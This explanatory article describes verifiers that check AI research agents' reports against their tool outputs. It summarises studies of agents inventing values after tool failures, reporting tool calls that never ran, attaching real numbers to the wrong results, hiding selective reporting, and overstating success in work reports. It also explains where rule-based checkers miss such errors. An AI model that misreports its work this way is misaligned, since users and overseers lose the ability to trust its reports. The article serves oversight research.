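# Verifier Agents That Check a Research Agent's Report Against Its Tool Outputs

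## What a verifier of agent reports does

A research agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that answers a question by using tools to gather or produce data and then reporting what it found. A verifier is a second model, or an ordinary program, that checks the report's statements against the data the tools returned. Most of the attention goes to numbers, because a wrong number looks the same as a right one. Developers use verifiers to score agents and to supply the reward in training, and an organisation can also use one to check a finished report before anyone acts on it. Most direct measurements of how well verifiers work date from 2026.

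### From question to report

Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The model receives a question and writes a tool request, such as a web search, a database query or code to run. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads it and then either sends another request or starts writing the report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as planning, searching and summarizing, and treats the report as the last summary.

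The record of a research agent's run consists of the tool calls, tool outputs, messages and any result files that someone has saved. For example, according to OpenAI's developer guide for its deep research models, a response contains a list of the searches, page openings and code executions that led to the answer, followed by a message with the answer.

Readers usually see only the agent's final message. The sample code in OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* prints the last item of the response. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested agents on searches from a historical archive, and his instructions included "The user cannot see the tool result; report what they need to know." Even researchers have trouble getting the steps taken by commercial agents that run in a web page. Zhan and colleagues had to write software to reconstruct those steps from the page because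 the products offered no structured logs. Sometimes the model that writes the report has not seen everything either. In the Research feature that Anthropic describes, a lead agent gives parts of the question to subagents, which search in parallel and return a condensed version of what they find.

A human analyst can at least answer questions about where a figure came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that an agent's report often goes to people who never see the code, the logs or the intermediate files. A verifier checks the report against these records for readers who cannot do so themselves.

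### The four steps of a check

The procedure is older than research agents. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier fact-checking systems that split a text into small claims, retrieve evidence for each and judge whether the evidence agrees. One of them, SAFE, searched Google for evidence. A verifier of agent reports follows the same steps but uses the record of the agent's run as its evidence.

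**Extracting claims.** A sentence in a report may contain several claims, and each needs its own verdict. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on financial questions, requires each claim to stand alone and keep the key qualifiers of the original. "Sales rose 8% in Europe" and "sales rose 8%" are different claims, and the record may support only one of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who checked scientific papers written by agents, extract only numbers. Their program picks out every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent and skips plain whole numbers, which are mostly counts, indices and years. It keeps the 160 characters around each number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. Claims that the extraction misses get no verdict, so a clean result covers only the extracted claims.

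**Finding the relevant part of the record.** Records are long. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), the runs of a personal-assistant agent had a median length of 53 recorded events, 20 of them tool calls. The paper's verifier, Sauron, keeps the record outside the model's context and fetches small pieces of it by query. A verifier also needs a rule for what counts as evidence. *AgenticFinBench* counts tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations whose inputs appear in the record, but not the agent's own reasoning, plans or restatements. This exclusion is easy to get wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed during development that their program had indexed the agent's own finished paper as evidence, and they removed it because a number in the paper could then be used as evidence for itself.

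**Comparing.** In one run that Sanayei and colleagues describe, the agent saved a report that gave total Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data its tools had returned added up to $1,832.48. A program can check a claim like this by comparing two values. A person or model has to read and interpret a passage to check a looser claim, such as that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off purchases. Sauron sends such claims to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the verifier's earlier reasoning cannot influence the judgment.

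**Giving a verdict.** Four verdicts cover the possibilities:

- *Supported*: the record bears the claim out.
- *Contradicted*: the record holds something incompatible with it.
- *Unsupported*: the record holds nothing that settles the matter either way.
- *Cannot tell*: the claim is too vague to check, or the verifier could not read the evidence.

Published schemes rarely distinguish all four, and their labels can mislead anyone who compares them. *ResearcherBench* (2025) uses "yes", "no" and "unknown", with "unknown" for ambiguous claims and for sources that fail to load. It allows a "yes" when the source contains only part of the claim, whereas *AgenticFinBench* requires support for all the substantive content. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), the label "REFUTE" applies both when there is evidence against a claim and when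 a thorough search finds no evidence for it. Sauron grades a run against a list of criteria, marking each as met or unmet, and any criterion still open when the budget runs out is marked unmet.

### One sentence, four kinds of figure

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an agent queries the database of a city's bicycle-hire scheme and the tool returns this:

```
region   month     trips    median_minutes
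North    2025-06   41,830   11.4
South    2025-06   38,275   13.9
```

The agent then writes a sentence about how long a typical hire in the North lasts. The number in that sentence can relate to the record and to the world in four ways.

| Kind of figure | Sentence in the report | Where the number stands |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | "In June 2025 the median hire in the North lasted 11.4 minutes." | In the North row, under median minutes |
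| Misattributed | "In June 2025 the median hire in the North lasted 13.9 minutes." | In the record, but for the South |
| Absent | "In June 2025 the median hire in the North lasted 12.1 minutes." | Nowhere in the record |
| Correctly copied from wrong data | "In June 2025 the median hire in the North lasted 11.4 minutes." | In the North row, but the database had lost every hire longer than an hour, and the true median is 12.6 |

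A misattributed figure passes any check that only tests whether its digits appear somewhere in the source. In an example from *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on the model GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of the games publisher Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256. The agent copied that number correctly from a company filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group; the whole group held 2,854,645. Zhu and colleagues therefore give every number three separate verdicts. The *value* verdict covers whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, and the *binding* verdict covers whether the number belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope that the claim names. The *support* verdict covers whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding. The answer of 256 passes on value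 but fails on binding and support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same kind of error in scientific papers. One agent reported 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching entry in its files was a standard deviation from a different experiment.

If a figure in the report is absent from the tool outputs, the agent may have made it up, or it may have computed it while writing and saved nothing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label such numbers "not found" rather than fabricated. If the agent in the bicycle example reports 80,105 hires for the two regions together, that total appears nowhere in the output, but it can be found by adding the two rows. *AgenticFinBench* would count the total as supported because its inputs are in the record, while a program that looks only for the printed number would report it missing.

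The terminology is not settled. Zhan and colleagues use "misattribution" for a claim that its cited documents do not support but another retrieved document does. The citation is wrong in such cases, though the number may be correct. They use "fabrication" for any claim that the recorded evidence does not support, including numbers that would count as misattributed in the table above.

The kinds of figure also don't correspond one to one with the verdicts. In the example, both 13.9 and 12.1 are contradicted because the record gives 11.4 for the same quantity. If the query had returned only the row for the South, either number would be unsupported rather than contradicted.

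### Supported by the record, and true

A verifier that compares a report with its tool outputs checks whether the outputs support each claim, not whether the claim is true. If a tool returns a wrong figure and the agent copies it accurately, the report matches the output just as it would if the figure were correct, so comparing the two cannot reveal the error.

In *AgenticFinBench*, the auditing model first checks whether the record supports a claim. It then classifies the claim as verified, refuted or neither, using outside sources where needed. A claim that repeats an erroneous tool output keeps the label "grounded" even when outside evidence refutes it, because the error came from the source, not the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the same limit in their own checker. It can trace a number to a recorded result, but the experiment behind that result may still be flawed.

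Jeffries ran into the problem in a working system. An archive search tool fetched at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", but the archive held 4,772 documents for the year 1920. He wrote an answer stating that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from that year, gave it to three verifier models along with the tool output, and asked whether the output supported every claim in the answer. All three accepted it. The output arguably supports only the weaker claim that the search *returned* 20 documents, which Jeffries' grading rules allow an agent to make. A stricter verifier might have rejected "exactly", but it could not have detected the other 4,752 documents from the tool output. When Jeffries asked the verifiers whether such answers were *correct*, again giving them only the tool output, they accepted them about as often.

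A claim can also be true but unsupported, for example when a model remembers a figure from its training data and writes it down without looking anything up. If *AgenticFinBench* had flagged every unsupported claim as a hallucination, outside evidence would have confirmed between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims, depending on the agent. Whether a verifier should flag true but unsupported claims depends on whether the reader needs to know where each number came from or only wants to avoid false ones.

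### Counting catches and false alarms

Researchers measure a verifier by giving it claims whose status they already know, usually because people have labelled them or because the researchers planted the errors, and counting what it does with each. Here is an invented result for 200 claims.

| | Verifier flags | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 16 | 144 | 160 |

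The *catch rate* is the share of false or unsupported claims that the verifier flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, here 16 of 160, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 46, or 65%. Sanayei and colleagues also subtract the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, which gives 65 points in this example. This difference is useful because a verifier that flags every claim has a perfect catch rate but a difference of zero.

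Precision depends heavily on how many of the claims are unsupported. If the same verifier checks 200 claims of which only 4 are unsupported, it will catch 3 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, so roughly one flag in eight will be right, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged. Precision measured on a test set full of planted errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on a report with few errors.

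Claims that the verifier marks "cannot tell" must be counted as either flagged or accepted. If the verifier was undecided about 6 of the unsupported claims and 30 of the supported claims accepted above, counting those as flagged would raise the catch rate from 75% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 29%.

The most misleading term is "recall", the share of the positive class that a method finds, because researchers choose which class is positive. If unsupported claims are positive, recall is the catch rate, 75% in the table, and precision is 65%. If supported claims are positive, recall for the same verifier is the share of supported claims it accepts, 144 of 160, or 90%, and precision is 94%.

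Two of the 2026 papers report a recall of 0.97, but they define a positive in opposite ways. Sanayei and colleagues count unmet criteria as positive, so their figure is a catch rate, but it covers failures of the agent's task in general, not only false statements in its report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count traceable numbers as positive, so their figure means that the language model used as verifier accepted 91 of 94 traceable numbers. Their counts also show that the model flagged 24 of the 35 untraceable numbers in the same test, a catch rate of 69%.

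## How false figures get into an agent's report

False figures get into a report at two stages. While gathering data, the agent may make up a value when a tool fails or never runs. While writing the report, it may attach a real result to the wrong experiment, calculate a new number without saving it, or claim more than the results show. A search for invented numbers would miss many of the errors made during writing, so it matters how common errors are at each stage.

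### What fails in papers written by agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents the same fifteen open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The problems came from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran experiments with no time limit, and handed in a new paper with its own code and logs. The instructions required the numbers in the paper to trace to entries in the logs.

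A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged the 135 papers. Only 21 passed the integrity check, which covers whether a paper describes the work truthfully. Eleven of these came from the agent running on GPT-6 Astra, six from the agent on GPT-5.6 Sol and four from the agent on Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had no passes, and no paper met every condition its scientist had set. The most successful agent ran on the same model that judged the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, it passed 12 of them, compared with 6 for the original judge.

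A paper fails if it misses even one criterion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 469 failures in the judge's 2,376 criterion checks, or about four failures in some eighteen checks for each paper that failed. The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of criterion.

| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
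| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent kept to the method stated beforehand | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The comparison with older methods is honest | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| No results typed into the code by hand ("hard-coded") | 1% |

In one failed paper, the agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 passes through the data, but the logs stopped at 320. In another, it reported ten repeat runs but had done nine. Lee and colleagues describe the most common failures as claims of work that was never done, mismatches between the paper and its code, and numbers that contradict the recorded evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues prefer to call the general pattern misreporting, because the agents did work that resembled what they described. Both descriptions fit the paper that reported ten runs,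 because the tenth never happened but the other nine did. The 1% figure for hard-coded results supports calling the pattern misreporting, but only to the extent that the judge would have noticed a typed-in result among thousands of lines of code.

MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of agents on open-ended machine-learning research, reported "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. That category includes both experiments that never ran and experiments that ran badly. Studies from 2026 have measured several causes of false figures separately, but on different agents and tasks, so their rates cannot be combined into a breakdown of the 80%.

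### A tool fails and the agent fills the gap

When a file is missing, a database is locked or a web service times out, an agent can try another way to get the data, report that the data is unavailable, or give an answer it has no basis for. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents do each. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, wrote 30 tasks with known answers, and planted one of nine kinds of fault in each run. Four agents did 525 faulted runs each. A judge model compared every final answer with the correct one.

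| Model | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

A more capable agent does not always give fewer false answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but stated a false one more than three times as often.

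False answers depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data and gave no error, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs did, and in 78.1% the agent reported the failure or gave no result. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, but the true total was 48,750.

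Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times ended with a false answer in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. This is evidence against the idea that agents kept retrying until they gave up and made something up. When the data was incomplete or garbled, they hardly ever tried again, and Kaynar and colleagues conclude that they accepted it as valid on first contact. A further experiment kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

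Kaynar and colleagues call every such answer a fabrication. The word doesn't fit the revenue figure well, because the agent calculated it correctly from the rows it had. A verifier comparing 32,000 with those rows would find it supported. The pooled rate of 17.3% therefore includes both invented values and correct arithmetic on bad data, and the second kind of error needs a different check.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, removed this ambiguity by using a tool that never returned a usable value. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts held only in fictional company systems, such as an account balance. They forced the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call the tool, and returned the same broken result every time. Their main analysis covers the 688 requests for information that the tool claimed to provide. Under a typical operator's prompt, 14.10% of responses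 were dishonest. Nearly all of these stated a value as fact, and the rest refused with a false excuse, such as a policy that did not exist.

These dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply indicated an error. There were none when the reply had an error status. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 45.3%, depending on what was wrong with the value. It was highest when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Sethi and colleagues count both invented values and responses that pass on a garbled string such as "#Zx!!" as the account balance. A reader would spot the garbled string at once, but an invented balance of $4,182.30 would look normal.

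Truncated data produced the most false answers in the first experiment and the fewest in the second, but the two experiments truncated it differently. The half-empty sales table in the first looked complete, whereas Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, which made the gap obvious. Instructions to the agent also seem to help only when it can notice that data is missing. When Sethi and colleagues made the model state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to give a value that no tool had returned, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not fall for partial data.

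### The agent reports a call it never made

In some runs, the agent reports the result of a lookup that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted such cases in 50 or 200 runs per model for 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A rule flagged a run if the agent had received no tool output but still presented a result as coming from a tool. Most of the models are old by 2026 standards, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

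The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are lower bounds. A language model judging the same runs flagged about 1.5 times as many, but no human labels yet show which of the two counts is right.

Much of the problem came from the software around the model. The agents had to write a line requesting a tool call, wait for the result, and later write a line beginning "Final Answer". If a model wrote both lines at once, the program took the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. The answer then contained whatever result the model had predicted. Gurram found this in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model had made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this interface, and in 93.5% with one where the model issues tool calls in a fixed format.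 These rates therefore depend on the program as well as the model.

A small trial with real tools suggests that simulating the tools did not cause the unsupported answers. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated and real tools, and gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones. The tasks differed from those in the main study, so the trial is only weak evidence about the higher rates there. Gurram withdrew several claims from earlier versions of the paper, including one that a simple runtime monitor reduced false answers on every model that called tools. Most of the apparent reduction had come from the monitor declining to answer more often.

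Answers with no tool call behind them can look good to anyone who checks only the text. On 306 ordinary tasks, a crude scoring rule that looked for matching words accepted 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. When Gurram compared the answers with the calls that had actually run, 5.6% were correct. A false figure in such an answer is easy to expose when the record lists every call, because no output matches it.

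### A real number attached to the wrong result

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked in the agent's files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers, to find out what kind of false number appears in finished papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable and 53 were unsupported. Among the unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 were absent. The team deliberately sampled many numbers that its rule-based checker had already confirmed, so 53 of 211 is not an estimate of how common unsupported numbers are. After the team reweighted the results to correct for the sampling, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

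The mistakes follow a few patterns. Besides the standard deviation that an agent reported as an error rate, the annotators found cases like these:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| Accuracy measure of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the unmodified baseline |
| Average error over three repeat runs | The error of a single run, or a different kind of error |
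| Error of 0.144 for one version of a model | The error of a different version |
| Result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value from a settings file |
| Cost multiplier of 1.57 | The duration of a step, 1.57 seconds |

Some of these errors change a paper's conclusion. If a paper reports the baseline's score as the proposed method's, it contains no evidence that the method works that well. Reporting one run as an average hides how much the results vary.

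Both annotators co-wrote the paper. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The split between misattributed and absent numbers may also be unreliable, because an agent's files can hold so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made reported numbers wrong by changing their last digits, 88% of the altered values still matched some entry. An invented number would usually have a match too, so an annotator could label it misattributed instead of absent. The cost multiplier that matched a timing line may be such a coincidence. But the annotators found only a few matches with unrelated lines, and a match with the baseline run of the same experiment is less likely to be a coincidence, so misattribution is probably still the larger share.

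A correct number can also be attached to the wrong thing before the agent starts writing. Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, for instance London to Manchester in a weather request, after the agent had written the request and before the tool ran. The agent then received a correct answer to a different question. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed for other reasons, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly. A verifier can catch this error only if it compares the request the tool actually received with the question, because the figure in the report matches the tool's output.

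### A number worked out while writing

An agent may calculate a sum, ratio or average while writing and save only the inputs, as with the combined total in the bicycle-hire example. The result is then missing from the record even though the agent didn't invent it. Of the six absent numbers in the sample from *Into the Unknown*, some were quoted from earlier literature, some seemed to have been derived by the agent while writing, and some had no apparent source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say they cannot establish from the files that any of the six was fabricated. They also read 14 numbers from Claude Opus 5.5's papers that their checker had been unable to confirm. Some, in sentences crowded with figures, were traceable after all, while others had been computed during writing and appeared in no file.

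In 99 of these papers, the average share of numbers found in no result file ranged from 0.8% to 6.6%, depending on the agent. Invented numbers may be more common than this suggests, because most wrong numbers match a number in some result file by chance.

Unsaved arithmetic can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a software project in which an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. The user noticed the jump and asked about it, and the agent then had to correct the project's saved status file as well. Until then, a later agent reading that file would have had no reason to doubt the 14.

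### Overstated success

That example comes from a study of coding agents in everyday use, whose reports tell a developer what the agent changed and whether the changes work. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 of these reports from recorded conversations and compared each with the agent's preceding actions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record supported, so not all of these claims were false.

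To see what goes wrong, the team sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", though the agent had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", though the saved output showed only that a check had run |
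| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A cause stated as fact when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

The real work these agents did makes their false claims more convincing. The agent that wrote "Done" had already merged the code and passed 225 tests. Another agent started a plugin in 19 milliseconds using a stand-in for the real application. It then told the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung on the next try. The tests and completed steps support a narrower claim than the one in the report.

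Only 11 of the 339 claims, or 3.2%, were misreported quantities. This doesn't show that numbers are the safest part of an agent's report, because the 339 claims are ones that a user noticed, and a program that fails to start is much easier to notice than a wrong count in a summary. Coding reports also tend to be about whether something works, while a research paper may contain more than a hundred measured values. The share in the random sample of 435 reports would be a better guide, but Yang and colleagues do not give it.

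Research agents can also overstate success even when each number is accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Each submitted score came from a real run, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the disallowed selection. A verifier that only traced each score to its run would have found nothing wrong, so it would also have to count the runs that the agent left out.

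## Matching reported numbers to recorded outputs by rule

A program can check a report's numbers against recorded tool outputs without using a language model. It needs one rule for when two numbers count as equal and another for when they describe the same thing. The second rule is much harder to write than the first, which fits in one line of code, but a checker without it accepts most false figures.

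### Searching for the value

The simplest check passes a claim if the reported value appears anywhere in the record. Programs save results to many decimal places and reports round them, so comparing digits exactly would fail. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore count a match when the recorded value lies within half a unit of the last decimal place in the report. For example, a reported 0.46 matches anything from 0.455 to 0.465. If the report gives a percentage, the program also tries the recorded value multiplied by 100, so 8.04% matches a saved 0.0804.

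This check rejects few numbers, even unsupported ones. When the team tried it on the hand-labelled numbers from *Into the Unknown*, the test on open research problems described above, it accepted every traceable number and between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones, depending on the sample. In the papers held back for a final test, 69% of the numbers it accepted were traceable, about the same share as if it had accepted every number.

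Most of the unsupported figures in these papers were misattributed, so by definition they appear in the files. A tighter tolerance would not help, because a misattributed number can exactly match a value from the wrong source. The search is no better at catching invented numbers. It also found matches for 88% of the deliberately altered values mentioned earlier, which the team made by adding seven to the last digit of each reported number (0.4583 becomes 0.4590).

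### Matching the words around the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a reported number with the labels attached to the recorded one. It uses no language model, so it gives the same verdict every time, and it shows which entry it based the verdict on.

The checker starts from the paper's LaTeX source. Agents often define macros, short commands that insert a computed value into the text, so the checker replaces each macro with its number. It deletes the bibliography and extracts numbers with their surrounding text, as described earlier. It then drops any number with a single significant digit, because a value such as 0.5 matches too many unrelated entries.

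The checker accepts as evidence only result files that a program wrote, such as structured data files, tables, logs and plain-text output. It ignores the agent's code, the agent's written notes and the paper itself. It records every number in a result file with a description that includes the file's path. For a table, the description also includes the column header and the first fields of the row; for a log, it includes the whole line; for a structured file, it includes the chain of names leading to the value. The checker sets aside matches in bulk data, such as tables of more than 200 rows or lists of more than 20 numbers, because a summary figure in a paper rarely comes straight from raw data.

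It then scores how well the description of each matching entry fits the claim. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

```
score = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )
```

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share. The denominator grows with the total number of different words, which lowers the score of long, generic descriptions that overlap with almost everything. If several entries match the value, the checker keeps the highest score.

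According to the invented bicycle-hire table from the first section, the sentence "In June 2025 the median hire in the North lasted 11.4 minutes" is true. Without digits, small words and the file name, the sentence supplies six words (June, median, hire, North, lasted and minutes), and the entry for 11.4 supplies three (median, minutes and North). All three are shared, and the two sets contain six different words in total, so the score is 3 / (√6 × √6), or 0.50. If the sentence instead gives the South's figure, 13.9, it shares only "median" and "minutes" with that figure's entry, and the score falls to 2 / (√7 × √6), or 0.31. The false sentence still passes, because the checker requires only 0.12 and scores only the entries whose value matches, so it never compares the sentence with the 11.4 entry, which fits it better.

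A good score can also arise by chance when a file holds many similar numbers under similar names. To test for this, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values placed in the same sentence. It makes them by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. It then computes

```
p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + 10)
```

This works like the p-value in statistics, the probability of getting a result at least this good by chance. A real value that beats all ten decoys gets a p of 1/11, or about 0.09. If even one decoy scores as well, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, which is over the checker's limit of 0.1, so the real value must beat every decoy to pass.

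The checker *certifies* a number that passes both tests, scoring at least 0.12 and beating the decoys. It marks a number *untraced* if the value appears nowhere outside bulk data. The rest are *unattributed*, meaning the value is in the files but the tests haven't firmly linked it to the sentence. The bicycle table has no other value near 13.9, so the false sentence would beat its decoys and the checker would certify it.

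### Two numbers worked through

The paper describes one number that the checker certified and one that it did not. In the first case, an agent wrote that the "half-chain entropy", a quantity from physics, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files match that value. The better match is 0.87487, saved as `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It differs from the reported figure by 0.00003, within the allowed 0.00005. The name and the sentence share "half", "chain", "entropy" and "bits", and the match scores 0.38, about three times the threshold. The ten decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749. None scores as high, so p is 1/11 and the checker certifies the number. The human annotators also judged it traceable.

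The second is the encoder result of 0.1000 from the previous section's table of misattributed figures. A plain search accepts the value because it matches 24 entries. The best match is a training setting that the agent had chosen, saved under `train_profiles`, and its description has little in common with a sentence about an encoder's result. It scores 0.11, which is 0.01 below the threshold, so the checker leaves the number unattributed whatever the decoys score. The verdict is right, as the annotators agreed that the value came from the wrong source, but slightly more descriptive names in the settings file might have raised the score above the threshold.

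### How often certification is right

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker with different parts switched on, using all 211 labelled results, of which 158 were traceable. The last column shows how many values that had been altered to make them wrong each version would have certified.

| Rule | Numbers certified | Of these, traceable | Of these, unsupported | Altered values certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
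| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| Same, ignoring bulk data | 206 | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| Context score, no decoys | 103 | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Decoys, no minimum score | 120 | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoys | 85 | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

With both tests on, 78 of the 85 certified numbers were traceable (92%; 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The team fixed the thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so it could not have tuned them to these results. In the papers held back until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

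Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. Adding it cuts the unsupported numbers that get through from 48 to 8, although 63 traceable numbers also fail. The decoy test reduces the altered values certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, as the last column shows, but in the labelled sample it removes only one more unsupported number and rejects another 17 traceable ones. That sample contained only six absent numbers, so it could hardly show how well the decoys protect against invented ones. Someone worried only about misattribution could reasonably leave the decoys out.

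Counting shared words is a crude way to compare two descriptions, so the team also tried a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It did worse. On 129 results not used for tuning, the word-overlap checker certified 57, while the embedding version, tuned beforehand to the same precision, certified 21. With the decoy test added, the embedding version certified 54, but only 40 of those were traceable. The names in result files are terse, and a suffix such as "std" or "mean" may be the only difference between the name of a standard deviation and that of an average. Exact word matching keeps that difference, which a general-purpose embedding may miss because it is better suited to recognising paraphrases.

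The checker also has trouble with very large runs. It finished on 102 of the 135 papers. Of the rest, 15 exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, 16 were too big for the team's storage, and 2 failed.

### What an uncertified number means

The checker's high precision comes with low coverage. After weighting the sample to represent all the results in the held-back papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies 23% of them. The other 77% are not necessarily false. Among the uncertified numbers, an estimated 57% were traceable in the held-back papers and 72% in the papers used for development.

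If a reader treated every uncertified number as a flag, the checker would catch 87% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled sample (46 of 53). It would also raise false alarms on 51% of the traceable ones (80 of 158). The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in a typical paper, because the sample contained a larger share of certified numbers. In the held-back papers, the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers by the weighted estimate, so it would raise false alarms on the other two thirds.

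To find out why, the team examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry, and that entry scored higher than every decoy but just below the passing threshold. This typically happened in sentences that report several numbers, where most of the words describe other results. Suppose a six-word entry shares two words with the text around a number. If that text has ten words, the score is 0.17 and the number passes, but if it has twenty, the score is 0.09 and the number fails. In 6 other cases, the files held a dense grid of similar results, and the decoys matched neighbouring entries just as well. In the remaining 18, the wrong entry scored highest, most often a log line or an entry with a generic name.

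With no minimum score, the checker found 51% of the traceable numbers in the held-back papers instead of 34%, but its precision fell from 95% to 88% on the weighted estimates. Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept the stricter version and recommend sending any numbers it can't certify to a person. They also suggest having a language model sort those numbers first. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted more misattributed ones.

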